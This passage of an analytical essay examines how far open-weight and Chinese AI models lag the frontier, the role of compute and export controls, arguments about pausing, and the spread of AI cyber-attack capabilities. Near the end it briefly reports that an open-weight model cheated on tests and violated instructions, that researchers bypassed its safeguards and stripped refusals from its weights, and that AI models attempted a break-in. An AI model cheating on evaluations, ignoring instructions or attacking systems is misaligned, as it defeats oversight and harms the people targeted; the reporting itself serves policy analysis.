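Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The period term covers progress that all developers share, and the developer term covers whatever one company does better than others with the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model. The estimate for β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%.

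Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model in the first part of their sample, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. These figures are the basis for their claim that 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier comes from compute.

Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Microsoft's models did as well as a typical small developer's models trained with 60 times as much compute. DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold, too small to distinguish from chance. Even within one company, some models used compute more than 40 times as efficiently as others. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold. That figure probably overstates what a newcomer could save, because the model that used the least compute, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, is a cut-down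 version of a larger model, and the figure excludes the compute used to train the larger one.

The frontier comparison is also uncertain because it relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That much compute would take 100,000 H100s more than three years at 40% of their 16-bit peak, so the true figure is probably much lower. Even if it were a tenth of the estimate, compute would still explain about 84% of the improvement over Llama 2. Compute also remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues left out all models with outside compute estimates.

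The study's starting point, Meta's Llama 2, is a bigger problem, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, four months earlier. The 5,000-fold growth in compute is therefore measured from a later developer's model to a leader's largest one. Measured from GPT-4, the growth is less than 400-fold, even with the high estimate for GPT-4.5.

The 7.5-fold shared gain is also uncertain. It had already reached 7.8-fold by the middle of the sample and did not grow after that. Among the ten major developers alone, it was only about 2.2-fold and not statistically significant, possibly because much of the overall gain came from smaller developers adopting methods the large ones already knew. Many of the models are modified versions of the same base models, so the sample contains fewer separate training runs than its size suggests. The sample also ends in March 2025 and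 leaves out reasoning models, so it can't show how much the methods behind o1 and R1 changed the balance.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Measured lags are shorter than the formula predicts. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months.

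*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
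| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November 2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (1 December 2026) | 175 days |

A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. A developer that releases a model every six months, each 64 days behind at release, is about five months behind on average.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In their account, a closed model jumps ahead at the start of each era, and open-weight models then take about half as long to match it as they did in the previous era. Three eras are very few for a trend, and the analysts chose the tests for each era partly by taste. Their result is also compatible with a steady lag behind the best closed models, because open-weight developers can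 match an era's first model sooner while the leaders keep releasing better ones.

Other estimates of the lag are six months or more, often because they cover a single field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in understanding photos of furniture assembly. Tom's Hardware treats the cyber figure as a general gap, and its own nine-month figure is a projection.

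The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Developers can train on questions similar to those in public tests, and private tests have shown a gap almost twice as large. Some of that difference may come from badly configured servers at the companies that host open-weight models for these tests, which lower the models' scores. An index of released models also cannot show how long a leader used a model internally before selling it.

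### Why the lag is shorter than the formula predicts

With e = 4 and g = 2.8, the formula gives a four-month lag for a rival whose runs are worth a little under half as much as the leader's. A rival with a tenth of the leader's budget should be almost three times as far behind.

Part of the explanation may be that budgets differ more than training runs do. Leaders also spend compute on experiments and on serving customers. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of open-weight models has fallen further behind the frontier, but not dramatically. Later developers also get help that the formula leaves out, since they can skip failed approaches and train on a leader's outputs. If this help makes a rival's compute k times as productive, the lag becomes:

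t = ln(R / k) / ln(e × g)

With R = 10, a lag of four months requires k to be about 4.5. This is consistent with Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces a tenfold gap severalfold, but also with other explanations. If tests overstate how capable open-weight models are and the true lag is eight months, k only needs to be 2.

### What the frontier costs

A constant lag can still become harder to maintain. The next table uses the same middle rates and starts with a hypothetical frontier run that costs $100 million. The last column shows how long a developer with a fixed budget of $10 million would take to match each year's frontier.

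| Year | Cost of a frontier run | Cost of matching the year-0 run | Lag with a fixed $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1.7 years |
| 1 | $280 million | $25 million | 2.4 years |
| 2 | $780 million | $6.3 million | 3.1 years |
| 3 | $2.2 billion | $1.6 million | 3.9 years |

Any capability soon becomes affordable, but a developer whose budget doesn't grow falls further behind each year. To keep its lag constant, a developer has to increase its spending 2.8-fold a year, as the leaders do. Second Thoughts estimates that developing a cutting-edge model costs several billion dollars, which suggests that few companies can sustain that growth.

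Many people thought DeepSeek-V3 proved otherwise, but the $5.576 million that news reports often gave as the cost of developing it left out part of that cost. DeepSeek reported the figure in December 2024, based on 2.788 million H800-hours of training at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to DeepSeek's report, it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the $294,000 for R1.

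Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the full cost of developing DeepSeek-V3. By Cottier's central estimates, all the compute for GPT-3 cost about four times as much as its final training run, and the same ratio would put the compute for DeepSeek-V3 at around $23 million. The company's total investment was much larger. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs.

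The published figure is still useful for comparing DeepSeek-V3 with other final runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and guessed that such costs were falling about fourfold a year. By those numbers, DeepSeek-V3 cost roughly what one would expect for a somewhat later model. Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor's achievement, but his rate is close to the independent estimates.

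### Compute gaps and export controls

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's total spending on compute in 2025 was more than ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. If the two Chinese companies spent similar amounts, each spent less than a twentieth of what Anthropic did, and the simple formula gives a lag of at least 15 months for a gap of that size.

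Epoch AI guesses that the overall gap between American and Chinese developers hadn't changed much by April 2026, though it lacked good data on total budgets. It doubts that the gap in capability will narrow much over the following two to three years, because American companies are building datacenters with millions of GPUs while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be widening.

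For several years, Chinese companies could get around American export controls by renting chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips to third countries for companies based in China, but didn't expressly mention renting them out. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also relaxed the policy on direct sales, replacing a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review.

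In November 2026 the same agency issued a rule on rented computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips in any foreign datacenter that supplies large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Shipments to Brazil and the four Asian countries also need a licence, with an exception for American companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is around 750 H100s.

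Running at 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s could train GPT-3 in 12 days and DeepSeek-V3 in just over four months. A run the size of GPT-4's would take more than a year. Under the rule, later developers can therefore still rent enough computing power to train models that were at the frontier a few years ago, but it is much harder for them to rent enough to train the next frontier model.

The first reports of the rule's effects rely on unnamed sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* says that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A one-year interval would add about three months to its average lag, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. If the loss also halved the compute for each training run, the lag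 would grow by another three and a half months, according to the formula. Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and the rule could delay it until 2027.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that limits on distillation would mainly slow updates to existing models, while limits on renting overseas computing would affect the large pretraining runs behind new ones. The effect will vary by company. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the same article, says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend most on foreign datacenters, while others combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Operators that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

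Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro can't reflect the new rule, because Moonshot released the weights 15 days before the rule took effect. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, will be a better test. One of the unnamed sources expects it around the middle of 2027.

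## Would later developers slow down if the leaders did?

Researchers have measured how far later developers lag only while the leaders were advancing quickly. In the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. The usual objection in Washington is that Chinese developers would carry on at full speed and take the lead.

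Whether later developers would slow down depends on why the engineering barriers fall. They will slow down if they rely on what the leaders produce, but they can continue without it if they already know enough and chips keep getting cheaper. A slowdown may also only postpone progress, because hardware, money and ideas accumulate in the meantime.

### The dependence argument

Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the speedboat but can't pass it. The comparison holds only if later developers get much of their progress from the leaders and couldn't quickly replace that help themselves. The help consists of proof that something works, methods, answers to train on, and chips designed for the leaders' needs.

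There is good evidence for the first premise. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. The company had also considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but it fits Cottier's findings on the publicity about GPT-3. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls the whole benefit of following the leaders "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. Besides distillation, drafting includes waiting a few months to buy training data and reinforcement-learning environments, which sellers first offer to the leaders at a high price and later sell more widely for much less.

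The second premise is weaker. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese developers distil mainly because it is cheaper than paying experts, and that China has plenty of experts who could write the same material. It also describes distilled data as mostly a starting point for reinforcement learning, which produces the larger gains. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports this, although distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning on a smaller model. A developer without access to a leader's answers would therefore probably lose time and money but could still make progress.

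Chinese companies also do their own research. AI Under Heaven counts DeepSeek's compressed KV cache among their original contributions, but judges that most such work helps to build products that imitate American ones. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use a lot of compute for experiments. The two companies could redirect some of that work if there were nothing new to copy.

*America First* argues more narrowly that if Chinese developers need frontier models to make progress, their ability to keep up doesn't imply that they could take the lead when public American models improve more slowly. This claim seems easier to defend.

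### How long would a lead last?

Suppose a leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction v of its former speed, while its rival carries on as before. The rival draws level after:

t = L / (1 − v)

Epoch AI puts Chinese models seven months behind American ones on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A rival that didn't slow down would take 14 months to close a seven-month gap if the leaders went at half their former speed, and almost three years if they went at 80%.

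The lead would last longer if the rival lost the benefit of drafting. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would then be 13 to 14 months behind. This builds on work by IFP, an American think tank, which starts from the leading American companies' roughly 16-fold advantage in compute. IFP estimates that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about half of it. The lag formula, with the same middle rates as before, gives a similar result:

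ln 16 / ln(4 × 2.8) ≈ 1.15 years, or almost 14 months

The next table shows when the rival would overtake under different assumptions.

| What the rival can do | Leader stops completely | Leader continues at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its current speed | After 7 months | After 14 months |
| Only what its own compute supports | After 13–14 months | After 26–28 months |
| Only copy | Never | Never |

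If the leader halved its speed, a rival that can only copy, with a seven-month delay, would still get closer. For seven months, the rival would keep absorbing earlier advances at the old rate. The gap would shrink from seven months of progress at that rate to three and a half, and then stay there.

The middle row probably overstates how long the lead would last, because the rival would keep everything it had already learned from the leader. The true figure is more likely to be between those in the first two rows. IFP's estimate of what distillation is worth is also based on limited evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with small models. But all these figures depend on the rival's compute growing at the usual rate. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips makes that less likely for Chinese companies.

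Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, which is longer than the formula's estimate of just over 11 months. The essay concludes that safety rules would shorten the lead too little to matter. That may be true of testing requirements, but a long pause could use up even a two-year lead.

The effect on rivals also depends on how the leaders slow down. Under the formula, leaders who gave up half their compute would lose only about three and a half months of their lead, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's compute. They could also finish models as fast as before but hold them back for safety tests, which would deprive rivals of new models to learn from. If drafting is worth six months and the leaders delay each release by six months, ChinaTalk argues,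 the balance between the best available models may hardly change. But the delay would not slow the growth of capability inside the leading companies.

### If the knowledge is already widespread

The opposing argument is that a leader's progress only brings forward what others would have achieved anyway. On this view, experts can usually see the outline of the next advance. To make a model work on a task for days, for example, a developer might try summarising its earlier work, giving it a memory it can write to, training it on longer tasks or letting it delegate parts of the job. Developers can think of these options without a leader. Any well-funded team can run the experiments needed to find out which ones work, and more teams can afford to as compute gets cheaper.

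This argument is right about much of the existing technology. The free libraries for dividing a model among thousands of chips will remain available whatever the leaders do. Barnett's results on pretraining innovations also suggest that researchers outside the leading companies could keep finding new ones.

It is less convincing about speed. Stolen, leaked or released models and code plausibly do the most to help capabilities spread, followed by distillation, cheaper compute, growing collections of data, published details, rumours and staff who change jobs. Of these, only compute and data would clearly keep improving if no one were ahead. The first two on the list require a leader, or at least someone who has already built the model.

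Suppose the leaders stopped today and a rival with a sixteenth of their compute got no further help from them. If the rival's budget stayed the same and only chips improved, at 1.4-fold a year, it would need ln 16 / ln 1.4, or about eight years, to match today's frontier. If algorithms also kept improving, for a combined gain of fourfold a year, it would need two years. If it also grew its budget 2.8-fold a year, it would need the 14 months calculated earlier.

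Cheaper chips would therefore remove the barrier eventually, but a rival that wanted to overcome it soon would also need research and money, and the money may be harder to find. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. The large Chinese internet companies can draw on other income, and the government could pay, but smaller companies such as Moonshot would have trouble increasing their budgets that fast for long.

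### If unused potential builds up

AI safety researchers have argued for years about another objection to restraint, which is that some of the things progress depends on keep growing while developers hold back on others. Chip factories keep producing, companies train more engineers and investors accumulate money. When someone later takes up the neglected work, the easy improvements are still there, and people find them quickly because they have much more money to spend. This cancels part of the delay. Progress also becomes more abrupt, which gives governments and safety researchers less time to react to each step.

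The argument adds that time close to dangerous systems is worth more than time now. Researchers can study the actual problems, more people work on them and governments pay more attention. Let c be the share of a delay that faster progress later cancels, and w the value of a later month compared with a month today. A one-month delay then has a net value of:

1 − c × w

If half the delay is lost again (c = 0.5) and later months are worth twice as much as earlier ones (w = 2), the delay gains nothing. If only a fifth is lost (c = 0.2), each month of delay is worth a net 0.6 of a month. Both c and w are guesses, and the conclusion depends entirely on them.

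The argument doesn't justify speeding up everything. If every input to AI arrived a month earlier, dangerous systems would arrive a month earlier too, and no later slowdown would offset that. The argument applies best to neglected work that many people could quickly take up later, such as software that lets existing models act as agents, and least to chips and factories, because nobody can quickly make up for a factory that was never built.

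For the same reason, the result depends on what the leaders restrict. Suppose they agree not to train larger models for two years but keep buying chips as before. Spending grows 2.8-fold a year, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, so at the end they could start a run about 15 times as large as their last one. If they also stopped increasing their spending, the largest possible run would only double. A limit on training alone would create a large reserve of hardware, most of it held by the leaders. Their first models after the pause would probably restore their lead, and later developers would then have more to copy.

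Some critics reply that much of this hardware exists only because the leaders kept going. Chip makers designed processors with more memory and faster links because of the leaders' models, and the leaders' revenue paid for the datacenters. If the leaders had held back earlier, the stock of specialised equipment would have been smaller, and later developers would have faced more of the original barriers. This seems to be the best reply, since the development of Nvidia's chips after GPT-3 fits it well.

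Another reply is that finding unused abilities in existing models is itself progress, and that an impressive product attracts investment that wouldn't otherwise have come. Defenders answer that someone would soon have revealed the same abilities. The two sides then disagree about how soon, and about whether the early publicity increased total investment or only made it come sooner.

If capability doubles every year, doubling it today brings every later level forward by one year, however distant that level is. Critics sometimes argue that early gains compound, so that even a small advance today brings dangerous systems much closer, but this doesn't follow from exponential growth alone. Early gains would have a larger effect only if they also raised the growth rate, for instance by drawing in more investment or helping to automate research.

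### What would happen to each barrier

None of the three arguments fits every barrier, so the table pairs each barrier with the argument that fits it best. These pairings are all inferences from how the barriers fell in the past, because no frontier developer has slowed down long enough to test them.

| Barrier | What would happen if the leaders slowed down | Argument that fits best |
|---|---|---|
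| Recipe already published | It would stay public | Widespread knowledge |
| Recipe that needs a test at full size | It would arrive later | Dependence |
| Chip designed for large models | New designs would improve more slowly | Dependence |
| Price per operation | It would continue to fall | Widespread knowledge |
| Hardware for a larger run | It would accumulate if companies kept buying chips | Build-up |

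The match is most certain for published recipes, because nobody can withdraw a paper or a library that thousands of people have downloaded. It is less certain for chips, because Huawei now designs them for Chinese developers, whose demand would continue.

Prices could even fall faster. If the leaders ordered less high-bandwidth memory, a smaller developer might get it sooner and pay less. That would help later developers in the short run, at least those that export controls don't affect, even if manufacturers then built fewer factories.

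### How large a lead is enough?

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down by more, projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. The first row of the table of overtaking times covers this case, where the rival keeps its current speed. If Chinese developers depend even partly on American ones, democracies could slow down by more than Amodei suggests.

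Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, to make the lead as large as possible. Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may regret cutting off their rivals, because a country that follows closely might not overtake even a slowing leader. The simple calculation does little to support this, since a rival that has to rely on its own compute starts further behind. The companies would have reason to regret it if losing access pushed Chinese developers to build better research programmes, which is roughly what Zhang Yiming hopes ByteDance will do by refusing to distil.

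Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, questions whether any lead would be enough. People in Washington said they would be more comfortable with a slowdown if the United States were further ahead, but nobody Qian asked could clearly say how far. Qian attributes this to a fear of hidden Chinese advantages and argues that the usual examples are weak:

- China has many skilled researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
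- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips.
- Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and large Chinese platforms block outside crawlers, so developers in both countries pretrain on much the same text.

The choice of measure also affects how close China seems. Global Times, a state newspaper, cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. This is consistent with Epoch AI's seven-month gap, because a few points on a test can take months to gain, particularly near the top of the scale. But a reader who sees only the percentage would think a slowdown is much riskier.

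Qian's argument helps explain why American politicians might be no more willing to slow down with a 14-month lead than with a seven-month one. Amodei's limit still applies, because a long enough pause would use up either lead. Companies also might not keep to an agreement. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Global Times, expects every company to want the others to slow down while it keeps going. In that case, later developers would still have a leader to follow, though it might be a different company.

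## What does this mean for the spread of dangerous capabilities?

Cheaper training and published methods help anyone who wants to build a model, including one that can break into computer systems or help design a pathogen. Pilz and colleagues expect a dangerous capability to appear first in a general-purpose model from one of the few developers with the largest budgets, which may not notice the capability until customers are using the model. Developers with smaller budgets follow as the cost falls, and their number can grow quickly. Four years after OpenAI published GPT-3, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3, according to a count cited by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*.

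Specialised models may not follow this order, because some need little compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training an early version of AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a three-thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They think similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon.

### Training a model and running one

Running a dangerous model takes far less computation than training it. For a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens and then used to read or write T more, the ratio is:

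(6 × N × D) / (2 × N × T) = 3D / T

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, while a long simulated cyberattack might use 100 million. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the same model, so pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 440,000 times as much computation as using it for one such attack would.

A developer that sells access to its model lets customers use a capability without training anything, but it can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. If it releases the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. Stored at 4 bits each, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take up 800 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of five Nvidia B200s. A small criminal group could rent those, although it might need decades to afford a training run.

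### The UK institute's estimate

Governments have measured this spread most carefully for cyberattacks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public comparison of the cyber capabilities of open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones. AISI matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results, then compared their release dates.

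It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks. A technically trained person with little security experience could typically solve 18 of them, while eight called for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, in February.

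The second kind of test was an attack on a simulated network. One such test, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

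AISI has only a few such networks, so it considers the network result weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, so finishing one doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are.

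The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these figures. Results from its American counterpart, CAISI, support that warning. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks, but judged its overall capability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That put the model four months behind at cyber tasks and six months behind overall. It is therefore not safe to assume that governments would have 4 to 7 months to prepare for a dangerous capability in biology.

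### Has an open-weight model reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview?

AISI also cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump in capability that came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find software flaws and write working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) without human help.

Kimi K3, the first major open-weight model after the estimate, was well short of the frontier. The table combines figures from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The third column counts exploits that could run any code the attacker chose.

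| Model | ExploitBench score | Complete exploits | Average step reached in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| Leading American models | 76% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 |

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot AI may have trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so such answers would teach a model to program but not to attack. Even if this speculation is right, a developer can train the missing skill directly.

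Zhipu seems to have done that within weeks. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu said that the model used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Anthropic then ran its own version of ExploitBench, in which GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). By that measure, GLM-5.3 lagged Mythos Preview by just over four months.

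Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and one test can't show that two models are equally dangerous. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes separate tests by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks but also violated instructions.

Mythos Preview's own level is uncertain. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) reported that it completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the same outlet's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported 6 of 10 a month later. Frontier models had also improved by August. The leading American models wrote complete exploits for about half the flaws in the government test, while GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview succeeded in 12% and 14% of their attempts in Anthropic's test. The two setups may differ,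 but GLM-5.3 has probably caught up with Mythos Preview only at certain kinds of exploit writing, and it probably hasn't caught up with the best closed models.

### Testing models and repairing software first

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible users the critical period. The leading developer can use this time to test its model and warn others. Governments can learn from the results which capability will soon be cheap to reproduce, though testing doesn't raise any barrier for later developers. Testing fails to inform governments if the developer keeps the results to itself or the tests are too easy. In May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest short-form tasks, so those tests could no longer measure how much better the next model was.

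Software companies can also use the time to repair flaws. Attackers can still obtain a capable model, but they have fewer weaknesses to exploit. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to selected technology, security and financial companies and to organisations that maintain critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

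After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it. Suppose an open-weight model will be able to find the same flaw 120 days from now. If finding the flaw takes 30 days, writing the fix takes 45, and getting every user to install it takes 60, the last users are exposed for 15 days.

In practice, users may be exposed for longer, because publishing a fix shows attackers where to look. Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. Kumari reports that the model combined the two into an exploit in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. If an attacker has such a model, users have hours to install an update after the details are published, however long the lag between open and closed models is.

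An emergency in October 2026 showed that repair can go wrong even when friendly researchers find the flaw. Several teams had used AI to discover how to take control of websites that run on PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the sites whose server language is known, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. The plan was to distribute the fix before announcing the flaw, but the flaw became public more than six hours early (Mowshowitz, *The Hackening*, 2026). Volunteers did much of the repair work, and the first fix left out older versions of PHP. Sundararajan's *Black October* cites the chief executive of the network company Cloudflare as saying that attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions.

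Such emergencies may become routine. Large technology companies and open-source projects used to report a couple of dozen critical flaws a month and now typically report 600, according to Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026). AI has made finding flaws much faster, but people still do much of the work of fixing them and persuading others to update.

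### Defences in society

Other defences assume that attackers will get the model. Bernardi and colleagues divide them into measures that discourage harmful use, those that stop an attempt from succeeding and those that limit the damage. For attacks on a power grid, these might be better detection of intruders, AI-assisted security and spare equipment with a plan for rapid repairs. They work whichever model an attacker uses and however many developers can train one. They also don't restrict useful applications, while a filter that blocks questions about viruses hinders students and doctors.

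Some of these measures protect a different barrier, access to materials. A person who has learned from a model how to make a pathogen still needs materials to make it, so companies that synthesise DNA can screen their orders. Pilz and colleagues warn that defence may fail where attacking is inherently easier. For example, even a much better protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. Defences also take time to build. A hospital may need years to replace old equipment.

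### Controls on chips and compute thresholds

Chip controls raise the cost of training and limit how many copies of a model someone can run, though smuggling and renting can weaken them. The Decoder reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to export-controlled Nvidia GB300 chips. The controls do much less once a developer has released the weights, because a single attacker needs few chips. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities and shut down harmful uses, as Pilz and colleagues propose, but that wouldn't stop someone who uses their own server.

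A compute threshold imposes duties, such as safety tests, on any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators like this kind of rule because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

Better algorithms undermine a fixed threshold. If they reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of a each year, a capability that takes C operations today will fall below a threshold T after:

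t = ln(C / T) / ln a

If a capability first takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and the compute needed falls 2.8-fold a year, the rate estimated for predicting text, it will reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ in 2.2 years. A new method can bring it below the threshold much sooner. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1's mathematics scores, and Epoch AI estimates that R1's training compute was below the threshold and o1's was above it, though the estimate for o1 is speculative. A rule that counted only pretraining would leave another gap, because it would treat GLM-5.3 the same as GLM-5.2, which couldn't write a complete exploit in the government test.

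A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same capability. The rule would then apply to smaller and smaller organisations, and perhaps eventually to individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider both impractical and undesirable. The regulator could instead raise the threshold as the frontier advances and oversee only the leading developers. This seems more workable, and it covers the developers most likely to encounter new dangers first. But older capabilities would then spread without oversight, so defences against them have to be ready by the time those capabilities fall below the threshold.

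### Withholding methods and weights

Limits on publication preserve knowledge barriers. They should work best for details that others could rediscover only through expensive full-scale tests. Knowledge can still spread when staff change jobs, when others make the same discovery independently, or even when a developer announces a result. The limits also cost outside researchers the chance to check how a model works.

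Withholding weights does more to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, because everyone who can't train a model then has to go through a developer that can. But each developer decides only for itself. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's weights private, but Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 made some of the same abilities available to anyone. Theft or a leak has the same effect as a release. Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model on request, and the weights were on the internet a week later.

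A developer could release the weights and rely on built-in safeguards, but these are weak at present. Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic's researchers also altered the weights to suppress refusals, and the model could still do most of its normal work. Removing dangerous knowledge during training may be harder to reverse. Pilz and colleagues favour giving the weights only to approved researchers, which allows some outside study without making the weights public.

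### What people disagree about

Wide access has large benefits. AISI calls the release of highly cyber-capable weights a persistent and irreversible risk, but it also points out that users of open weights can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on a version that no company can withdraw. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. Bernardi and colleagues add that openness encourages competition and keeps a few companies from making all the decisions about AI.

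Defenders use open models as well. In July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off an attempted break-in by OpenAI's models. A water company that isn't on Anthropic's list of partners can download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for flaws in its own systems.

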